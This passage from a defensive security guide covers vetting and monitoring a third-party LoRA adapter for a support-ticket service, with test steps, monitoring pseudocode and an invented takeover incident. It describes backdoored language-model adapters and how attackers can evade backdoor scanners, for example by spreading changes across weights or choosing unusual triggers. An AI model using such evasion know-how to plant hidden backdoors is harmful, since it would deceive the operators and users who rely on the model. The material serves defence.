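Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not adapt to their detector, and they acknowledge that one who did could spread the malicious change more evenly across the weights. Lelle's method has a similar weakness, because an attacker who knows the common test phrases can choose a trigger unlike any of them. Perfect detection in these studies therefore applies to attackers who did not try to evade the test.

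*PEFTGuard* (2024), billed as the first backdoor detector for adapters, reports robustness against several adaptive attacks. But once a detector is public, an attacker can run it privately and keep changing an adapter until it passes. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, showed that an attacker without the original training data can turn a public adapter into a backdoored lookalike that keeps its normal behaviour.

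Some harmful adapters have no trigger for a scanner to find. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that reconstructs triggers detected 36 of 41 models that had fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that a publicly released scanner of this type flagged none of 18 models poisoned to behave in a biased way across a whole task, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content.

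For the support-ticket service, such an adapter might give every complaint about one product a low priority. An ordinary comparison of answers can reveal this if the test includes enough complaints about that product and somebody examines the results by topic. The methods therefore complement each other to some extent. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that defences built for one stage of a model's training and release rarely work against attacks from another, so running several scanners does not give complete protection.

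### Checking each request while the adapter runs

Obidov and colleagues' LoRAScan checks each request for signs of a trigger instead of judging the adapter as a whole. It measures the output of A at about 5 percent of the places where the adapter changes the model. If the values rise sharply at only a few words of a request, LoRAScan rejects the request before the model answers. It sets its baseline for normal values from 40 harmless prompts and adds about 30 milliseconds per request.

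In a test on 75 backdoored adapters for five models, it rejected 98.49 percent of the requests that contained a trigger and let through 96.59 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, the example service would wrongly reject about 341 of every 10,000 harmless tickets, and employees would have to sort those by hand. The test used a threshold that should in theory reject only about one harmless request in a thousand, so a company has good reason to measure false alarms on its own tickets first.

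The method also requires the adapter to stay separate from the base model while it runs, and it assumes that the base model is trustworthy. It would suit a company that has no alternative to a doubtful adapter, but here the company can stay on version 5.

A team that finds convincing signs of a backdoor should reject the version rather than try to repair it. Obidov and colleagues found that further training on clean examples reduced the average success rate of backdoors from 97.36 to 9.09 percent, but increased the rate of unwanted behaviour on harmless requests from 3.24 to 7.84 percent. Most of the other repair methods they tested barely weakened the backdoors.

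### Accepting or rejecting version 6

The support-ticket team can test the new version in five steps:

1. **Load the adapter in isolation.** An employee downloads version 6 by its full commit hash to a machine without passwords, customer data or access to the company's network. After the download, the employee blocks the internet connection, loads the adapter and logs every program it starts, every file it reads and every connection it attempts. The same log for version 5 shows what is normal. Any new connection attempt or shell command is a reason to reject the version.

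2. **Check the files.** The team scans them and accepts only safetensors weights, the settings, the model card and the licence. It compares the settings with those of version 5, especially the base model, the rank, the list of changed matrices and `lora_alpha`, the setting for α. Raising `lora_alpha` from 16 to 160 would make the adapter's effect ten times as strong without changing the weight file or its SHA-256 hash.

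3. **Compare the old and new weights.** For each matrix, the team calculates the size of B₆A₆ − B₅A₅ relative to B₅A₅, with the scaling factors included. It has to compare the products, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes both parts of the file but not the model. If one layer changed by 40 percent and the others by about 5, the team asks Northlake why. If Northlake trained version 6 from scratch, every layer may have changed a lot, and the comparison is of little use.

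4. **Compare the answers on fixed prompts.** Both versions sort the same 2,000 old tickets, with random variation in the answers switched off. The team then puts 40 test phrases in front of 100 urgent tickets and counts how often each phrase lowers the priority. The phrases should include text that outsiders can easily put in a ticket, such as order numbers, email signatures and legal references.

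5. **Have a person approve the result.** A named employee reads the results and asks Northlake to confirm the commit hash, using a phone number or email address from the team's earlier records. An attacker who has only a stolen upload token cannot answer that message.

The team should run the step 4 tests on the quantised configuration it will deploy. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that some quantised models kept their general quality but refused harmful requests much less often.

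Total accuracy can hide a serious change. Suppose version 5 sorts 1,880 of the 2,000 tickets correctly and version 6 sorts 1,884, but they give different answers on 58 tickets. Version 6 corrects 29 old mistakes and makes 25 new ones, and on the other four both versions are wrong in different ways. An employee can read all 58 in an hour or two. If 11 of the 25 new mistakes are fraud complaints that version 6 marked as low priority, the team should stay on version 5 and ask Northlake for an explanation.

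The team should also look at each phrase's rate in the phrase test, not only the average. If one phrase lowers the priority of 60 of the 100 tickets and each of the other 39 lowers one, the average rate is only about 2.5 percent. The highest rate is 57.5 percentage points above that, which clearly points to that phrase. The team should run the phrases on version 5 as well, because some may lower a ticket's priority for harmless reasons.

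### What a pass does not prove

Passing all five steps makes a crude attack unlikely, but it does not show that the adapter has no backdoor. If the team finds no errors of a certain kind in the 2,000 old tickets, it can be about 95 percent confident that such errors affect fewer than 0.15 percent of similar tickets. That estimate does not apply to an attacker's ticket, because the attacker writes it to contain the trigger.

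The comparison also assumes that version 5 is sound. If version 5 already has a backdoor, version 6 can have the same one, and the comparison can show no suspicious difference. Northlake's confirmation rules out a stranger's upload, but not a dishonest employee or poisoned training data that Northlake never noticed.

The company can limit the damage from a backdoor that its tests miss. The service should reject any model output that isn't a permitted priority label. A simple rule outside the model can also send every ticket that mentions fraud to an employee, whatever priority the model gives it.

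## Monitoring repositories and responding to changes

Once the support-ticket service loads everything from its mirror, a change at the hub can no longer affect it. The team still needs to know if Northlake fixes a flaw, switches to a new licence or loses its account before it considers another version of the adapter. Other programs in the company, such as a data scientist's notebook, may also still load the adapter directly from the hub. A short script that regularly requests information about each component and compares it with saved values can catch most of these changes.

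### What to record for each component

The hub returns a record for every public model. Hugging Face's *HfApi Client* documents most of the record's fields, many of which are optional and depend on the request. *js-hub / types /api /api-model.ts*, by Hugging Face employee coyotte508, gives the fields' names in the hub's raw reply.

| What to record | Where to find it | What a change suggests |
|---|---|---|
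| Status code | The reply itself, with automatic redirects turned off | 307: moved. 401 or 404: deleted or private |
| Resolved name | `id`, after following any redirect | A rename or transfer |
| Internal repository ID | `_id` | A different repository under the same name |
| Creation date | `createdAt` | A different repository under the same name |
| Latest commit hash | `sha` | A new version on `main` |
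| Known commit | The list of commits on `main` | Rewritten history, if the commit is missing |
| Owner | `author` | A transfer |
| Files and formats | `siblings` | New code, or a pickle file in place of safetensors |
| Access restrictions | `gated` | The publisher now requires access requests |
| Licence | `license` in `cardData` | New terms |
| Disabled flag | `disabled` | The hub has blocked the repository |

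The internal ID is the most useful of these fields, because the hub assigns it and a stranger who registers an old name can't choose it. The Python library's documentation does not list the ID among a model's fields, so the script should read the raw reply. In that reply, `_id` is the repository's ID and `id` is its name, as shown in coyotte508's client code, *js-hub / lib /model-info.ts*. A script that compares `id` by mistake would miss every re-registration.

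According to Hugging Face's *Hub API Endpoints*, every repository created before the hub began storing creation dates has the same placeholder date, 23:29:04 on 2 March 2022. The placeholder doesn't interfere with detecting a replacement repository, since a repository that a stranger creates today gets today's date.

The ID and the date are probably not independent evidence. Hugging Face's *Webhooks* gives the ID of the old language model GPT-2 as `621ffdc036468d709f17434d`. Its first eight characters, read as a hexadecimal count of seconds since 1970, give exactly the placeholder time. The repository later moved from `gpt2` to `openai-community/gpt2`, which suggests that an ID survives a transfer. A team can check this by renaming a practice repository and comparing the IDs.

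The owner field is weak evidence that a repository still has the same owner, because it contains the account's name and still shows `northlake` after a stranger has registered that name.

The script should request the detailed file list, which adds each file's size and content hash. Comparing the hashes shows whether a new commit changed the weights or only the model card. If the licence field is `other`, the script should also save `license_name` and `license_link`.

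The script has to request the model's record rather than one of its files. *Hub API Endpoints*, an unofficial copy of the hub's technical reference, documents that an ordinary file download can also return 302 or 307, because the hub redirects the request to its file storage. A script that treated every 307 as a repository transfer would raise a false alarm whenever a download returned that code.

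If a stranger took over the repository's name before monitoring began, the script would record the stranger's ID as the expected value. To detect this, the team can compare the repository's creation date with its own download log. If the company first downloaded the adapter in March 2025 but the creation date is in August 2025, somebody has recreated the repository since that download.

### The decision logic

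In short pseudocode, one round of checks looks like this:

```
for component in inventory:
    reply = get_record(component.name, follow_redirects=False)

    if reply is a timeout, a rate limit or a server error:
        try again later
        continue

    if account_is_missing(component.account):
        alert("URGENT: anyone may be able to register this name")

    if reply.status is 401 or 404:
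        alert("Repository deleted or private")
        continue

    if reply.status is 307:
        alert("Repository moved to " + reply.new_name)
        reply = get_record(reply.new_name)

    if reply.internal_id != component.internal_id
            or reply.created > component.created:
        alert("URGENT: probably re-registered")
    else if component.approved_commit not in commits_on_main(reply.name):
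        alert("History rewritten")
    else if reply.latest_commit != component.last_reviewed_commit:
        alert("New commit to review")

    for field in licence, gated, disabled, file_formats:
        if reply[field] != component[field]:
            alert(field + " changed")
```

A re-registered repository usually lacks the approved commit, so a script that checked the commit history before the repository ID would report a rewritten history, which is often harmless. If the script checks the ID first, a missing commit triggers a separate alert only when the repository is still the same one.

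The script should handle server errors separately from deletions because a server error does not show whether the model exists. If the script treated a hub outage as a deletion, it would report every component missing at once, and the team would soon ignore its alerts. An outage longer than an hour should trigger its own alert because the script cannot check the repositories until the hub recovers.

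The script must not overwrite the saved values automatically. If it did, a re-registration would cause one alert and then look normal an hour later. An employee updates the record after deciding what the change means.

### Polling and webhooks

Polling means running such a script at fixed intervals. The hub also offers webhooks, which are messages it sends to an address the user chooses when something happens to a repository. Users can watch other people's repositories as well as their own, either a single model or everything under an account.

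| Event | What polling finds | What a webhook reports |
|---|---|---|
| New commit | A new latest hash at the next check | A content update, with the old and new hash of each changed branch |
| Moved or new tag | Nothing, unless the script also lists tags | The same kind of content update |
| Deletion | An error | A deletion |
| Transfer or rename | A redirect | A move |
| Repository made private | An error | A settings update that includes the new visibility |
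| Gating or disabling | A changed field | At most a settings update without details |
| Licence edit in the model card | A changed licence field | A content update like any other |
| Deletion of the publisher's account | A missing account | No event in the documentation |
| Re-registration of the name | A new internal ID | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the hub identifies a watched model by its type and name. After a transfer, the watch might follow the original repository or stay with the old name. The watch could report a stranger's new repository under the old name only if it stays with that name. The team can test this with two practice accounts, but it should not rely on webhooks to detect a takeover until it has.

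Webhooks have some practical drawbacks for a small team. The company needs an address reachable from the internet, and it should set a secret, which the hub includes with every message, so that it can detect false reports. Webhooks belong to user accounts, not organisations, so the company should create its webhook from a service account that will remain when employees leave. The limit of 1,000 messages per webhook in 24 hours is ample for a few repositories. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* shows how to create and list webhooks from a program, so the script can check daily that they are still active.

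A lost message is harder to notice than a failed check. If the company's receiving server is down when Northlake deletes the adapter, the team may hear nothing. A user can resend messages from the hub's history, but someone has to know that one is missing.

Polling has few such problems and stays well within the hub's rate limits. Each round takes about eight requests, with one for the record and one for the commit list of each of the service's three repositories, and one for each of its two accounts. In September 2025, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* listed a limit of 500 such requests per five minutes without a login. Checking every minute would use only 40 requests in that time. A small team should start with hourly polling and add webhooks if it needs faster warning of new commits.

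### How many replicas load the substitute

The value of faster checks depends on how the service loads its components. Suppose the example service still requested the latest version from the hub, with six replicas starting each hour, and a stranger's adapter replaced the genuine one. If the script runs every T hours and the team needs R hours to stop the downloads after an alert, the average number of replicas that load the stranger's adapter is

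6 × (T/2 + R).

If the takeover happens at a random time between two checks, the average wait until the next check is half the interval, or T/2. With a response time of one hour, daily checks give 6 × (12 + 1) = 78 replicas and hourly checks give 6 × (0.5 + 1) = 9.

The number of tickets affected matters more than the number of replicas. The stranger's adapter takes three hours and 20 minutes to spread across the fleet. The last column expresses the affected tickets as hours or minutes of the whole service's traffic, assuming that tickets arrive evenly and that the team removes all the affected replicas at the end of the response time.

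| How the team learns of the takeover | Average number of replicas | Worst case | Average traffic handled by the stranger's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily check | 78 | 150 | 11.4 hours |
| Hourly check | 9 | 12 | 21 minutes |
| Check every five minutes | 6.3 | 6.5 | 10 minutes |
| Immediate message | 6 | 6 | 9 minutes |
| Any of these, with a pinned adapter | 0 | 0 | None |

Checking repositories hourly instead of daily prevents most of the harm. Beyond that, response time matters more than how often checks run, and checking every five minutes instead of hourly saves fewer than three additional replicas. A daily check, the interval Google chose for its model catalogue, suits a service whose components are already pinned.

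An attacker who learns that the daily check runs at 09:00 could take over a repository at 09:05, and almost 150 replicas would load the wrong files. Running the check at an unpredictable time each day prevents attackers from timing a takeover this way. Assuming a one-hour response is also optimistic at night. If nobody sees the alert for nine hours, an average of 57 replicas load the wrong files even with hourly checks.

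The script can shorten the response by automatically stopping the scheduler from replacing replicas when it finds a new internal ID. This reduces the hourly figure from nine to about three. A false alarm would do little harm, because the 20 replicas already running would keep working. The script should not be able to do more than that, or an attacker who fooled it could shut down the service.

A delay before accepting new versions can also prevent the exposure. *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends waiting at least three hours before downloading a new software package. If the team checks hourly and responds within an hour, it stops downloads within two hours of any takeover, before a service with a three-hour delay would load a version published by the attacker. To add this delay, the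 team has to pin the model to a specific version and have a script update the pin once the waiting period has passed.

### False alarms and the order of alerts

Most new commits are harmless, such as corrections to the model card, added benchmark results or ordinary new versions. Suppose the three repositories receive 60 commits a year, of which 48 change only the model card. The script can identify these from the detailed file list, check that the licence is unchanged and put them in a weekly summary. The other 12 go through the tests for a changed adapter.

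Some false alarms come from normal activity on the hub. For example, opening a pull request also triggers a content update, so a webhook receiver should ignore changes to anything except `main` and any tag the company uses. A commit can also go missing because the publisher squashed the history to save space. A reply in *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* describes squashing as a feature for power users, so it should be rare enough for the team to ask the publisher each time.

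The table ranks alerts by urgency for a service with at least one program that still loads from the hub. If every program loads from the mirror, even the most urgent alerts can usually wait until the next working day.

| Alert | How soon | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| New internal ID or later creation date | Immediately | Stops downloads, isolates affected machines, returns to the mirror |
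| Publisher says it did not make a new commit | Immediately | The same, and warns the hub that someone has hijacked the account |
| Account missing | Within the hour | Removes the name from all code before a stranger can register it |
| Repository deleted or private | Within the hour | Loads the approved version from the mirror and asks the publisher for the reason |
| Repository disabled | The same day | Stops new downloads until it knows why the hub acted |
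| Known commit missing | The same day | Compares the current files with the saved hashes and asks the publisher |
| Commit that changes code, settings, templates or weights | Before the next update | Tests it as a new version |
| Redirect, with the old account still there | Within a few days | Confirms the transfer, rates the new owner and changes the name in the code |
| New licence or access rules | Before the next update | Saves the old and new terms and consults a lawyer |
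| Commit that changes only the model card | Weekly | Reads the change |

A redirect alert offers the best chance to prevent a takeover with little effort, although it looks like the least worrying of the higher-priority alerts on most lists because nothing has broken. Legit Security advises replacing every redirected name with its destination address, as the team did for its fallback model.

Two alerts together can be more significant than either alone. For example, a new commit deserves attention the same day if it comes from an account that has been inactive for two years or if it replaces a safetensors file with a pickle.

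### What the monitor cannot see

An attacker who uses a stolen upload token leaves the internal ID, creation date and history intact, so the script reports only a new commit. Whether the team recognises the attack depends on its tests and the publisher's answer. The record looks just as normal if someone buys or hijacks the entire account.

Polling can also miss a change. Suppose a hijacker uploads a malicious version at 10:05 and resets `main` to the earlier commit at 10:50. The checks at 10:00 and 11:00 find the same hash, although four or five replicas may have loaded the malicious files in between. A webhook would have reported both changes. The company's download log would also contain the unfamiliar hash, so the script should compare the log with the list of approved hashes, which requires no information from the hub.

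An intruder inside the hub, as in the July 2026 breach, could make it return false records. The script also does not watch copies stored elsewhere, such as in a cloud catalogue, an old container image or the company's own mirror.

The script also does not check Northlake's web domain, and if the domain expires, a stranger could hijack the account. The team can look up the expiry date in public domain registration records and write to Northlake a month beforehand.

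### Responding to a takeover

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the US government's general guidance on security incidents. Its publisher, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that all six functions of its security framework matter for incident response: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For a repository takeover or deletion, a company that has an inventory and a mirror has already done much of this work. CISA's alerts on attacks against software packages give more specific steps, most of which need only small changes to apply to models.

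To stop the downloads, the team pauses the scheduler and blocks the repository at the firewall. In the example, pausing the scheduler also preserves evidence, because each replica's disk is deleted along with the replica. If the team waited until the next morning, most of the affected machines would no longer exist.

To preserve evidence, the team disconnects the affected replicas from the network but leaves them running until it has copied their disks and memory. It also saves the hub's record, the commit list and the files of the suspicious version, because the attacker or the hub may remove them. After the Nx Console attack, CISA recommended examining automated pipeline logs, cloud audit records and affected developers' machines. The team should store all this evidence where the replicas cannot change it.

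Reading the logs may take longer than expected. Hugging Face wanted to analyse its July 2026 intrusion with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs. The company instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. That model also belongs in the inventory, with its version pinned and a copy in the mirror.

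**The team needs to find out which replicas loaded which version.** For software packages, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) recommends searching lock files, which record the exact version of every package in a project. A model rarely has such a file, so the team searches the download log for unapproved commit hashes instead. It also searches caches, container images and proxies for saved copies of the malicious version, because a replica could otherwise load it again after the cleanup.

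CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* lists the exact releases that users of Axios, a popular JavaScript package, should go back to and a folder they should delete. The team should be just as specific when it returns to an approved version. It starts new replicas with the adapter from commit `7c1e9ab` in the mirror instead of trying to repair the old ones.

After the Nx Console attack, CISA told affected organisations to replace every secret that their pipelines could reach, whether or not anyone had seen it being stolen. The example service would need to replace its hub token, database password and ticket system key. The team should isolate the affected machines first, or the malware could steal the new secrets. If the malicious version contained only safetensors weights and no code, the team need only replace secrets that appeared in the model's input.

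The team contacts the publisher outside the repository, using contact details from its own records, as it does when confirming a new version. A comment on the model's page is a poor choice because whoever controls the repository can hide comments or turn off discussions.

Users can report a suspicious change to Hugging Face, which has a dedicated email address for security reports. A useful report contains the full repository name, the old and new internal IDs, the commit hash and the times of the first and last download. Hugging Face can block the repository for everyone, which protects users who don't monitor it themselves.

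Data breaches and licence changes may require a lawyer. If an attacker may have seen customer data, the company may have to notify customers and regulators. In the European Union, it generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator. A licence change is less urgent, and the service stays on the approved version while a lawyer compares the saved terms with the new ones.

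After a simple withdrawal, the company has no malicious files to find or secrets to replace, so it only needs to switch to the mirror and ask Northlake for the reason.

### A takeover of the adapter, from first signal to restored service

This incident, like the company, is invented. Version 5 of the adapter is already in the mirror, but the team has not finished switching the replicas over, so they still request the latest version from the hub. The service sorts 600 tickets an hour, or 30 per replica. A new replica starts every ten minutes, and the monitor runs every hour, on the hour.

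| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Tuesday 12 January 2027**, 10:00 | The monitor reports that `northlake/triage-lora` redirects to `lakeworks/triage-lora`. The internal ID and latest commit are unchanged. |
| 15:00 | Northlake confirms by phone that Lakeworks has bought it. The team plans to change the name in its next release, on 26 January. |
| **Wednesday 20 January**, 17:00 | The monitor reports that the account `northlake` is missing. An employee corrects the name in `serve.py` and leaves the change for a colleague to review in the morning. |
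| 18:22 | A stranger who has registered `northlake` publishes a new `triage-lora`. The redirect stops working. |
| 18:25 | The first replica loads the stranger's adapter. |
| 19:00 | The monitor finds status code 200 instead of 307, a new internal ID, a creation date of 20 January and a pickle file in place of the safetensors weights. Commit `7c1e9ab` is missing. It phones the employee on call. |
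| 19:20 | The employee pauses the scheduler and searches the download log. Six replicas, started between 18:25 and 19:15, loaded the unknown commit `b90d3f1`. |
| 19:28 | The employee cuts the six replicas off from the network and from new tickets. The other 14 continue with the genuine adapter. |
| 19:45 | Copies of the six disks and memories are complete, along with the stranger's files and the hub's record. |
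| 19:50 | The pickle file may have run code, so the employee revokes every secret the replicas held. This also stops the 14 healthy ones, and new tickets wait in a queue. |
| 20:00 | Twenty new replicas start from the mirror with new secrets. |
| 20:25 | The new replicas sort a set of test tickets correctly and begin to work through the queue of about 350. The service is restored. |
| 20:40 | The team reports the repository to the hub and calls its contact at Northlake, who alerts Lakeworks. |
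| **Thursday 21 January** | Employees sort the 114 affected tickets again and find nine fraud complaints that the stranger's adapter had marked as low priority. A lawyer assesses whether customer data left the six machines. |
| **Friday 22 January** | The hub disables the stranger's repository. The team finishes the move to the mirror and blocks the service's access to the hub. |

The affected replicas ran for a total of 228 minutes, or 3.8 hours, before 19:28. Among them, the first ran for 63 minutes, the next for 53, and the last for 13. At 30 tickets an hour, the total running time accounts for the 114 tickets.

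The company had eight days to prevent the attack by changing one name. Its worst mistake was leaving the alert about the missing account until the next morning, even though the alert meant that anyone could take the name that evening. If the company had checked daily at 09:00 instead of hourly, and still taken 20 minutes to respond, 90 replicas would have loaded the stranger's adapter. By then, the scheduler would have deleted about 70 of them, along with their disks.
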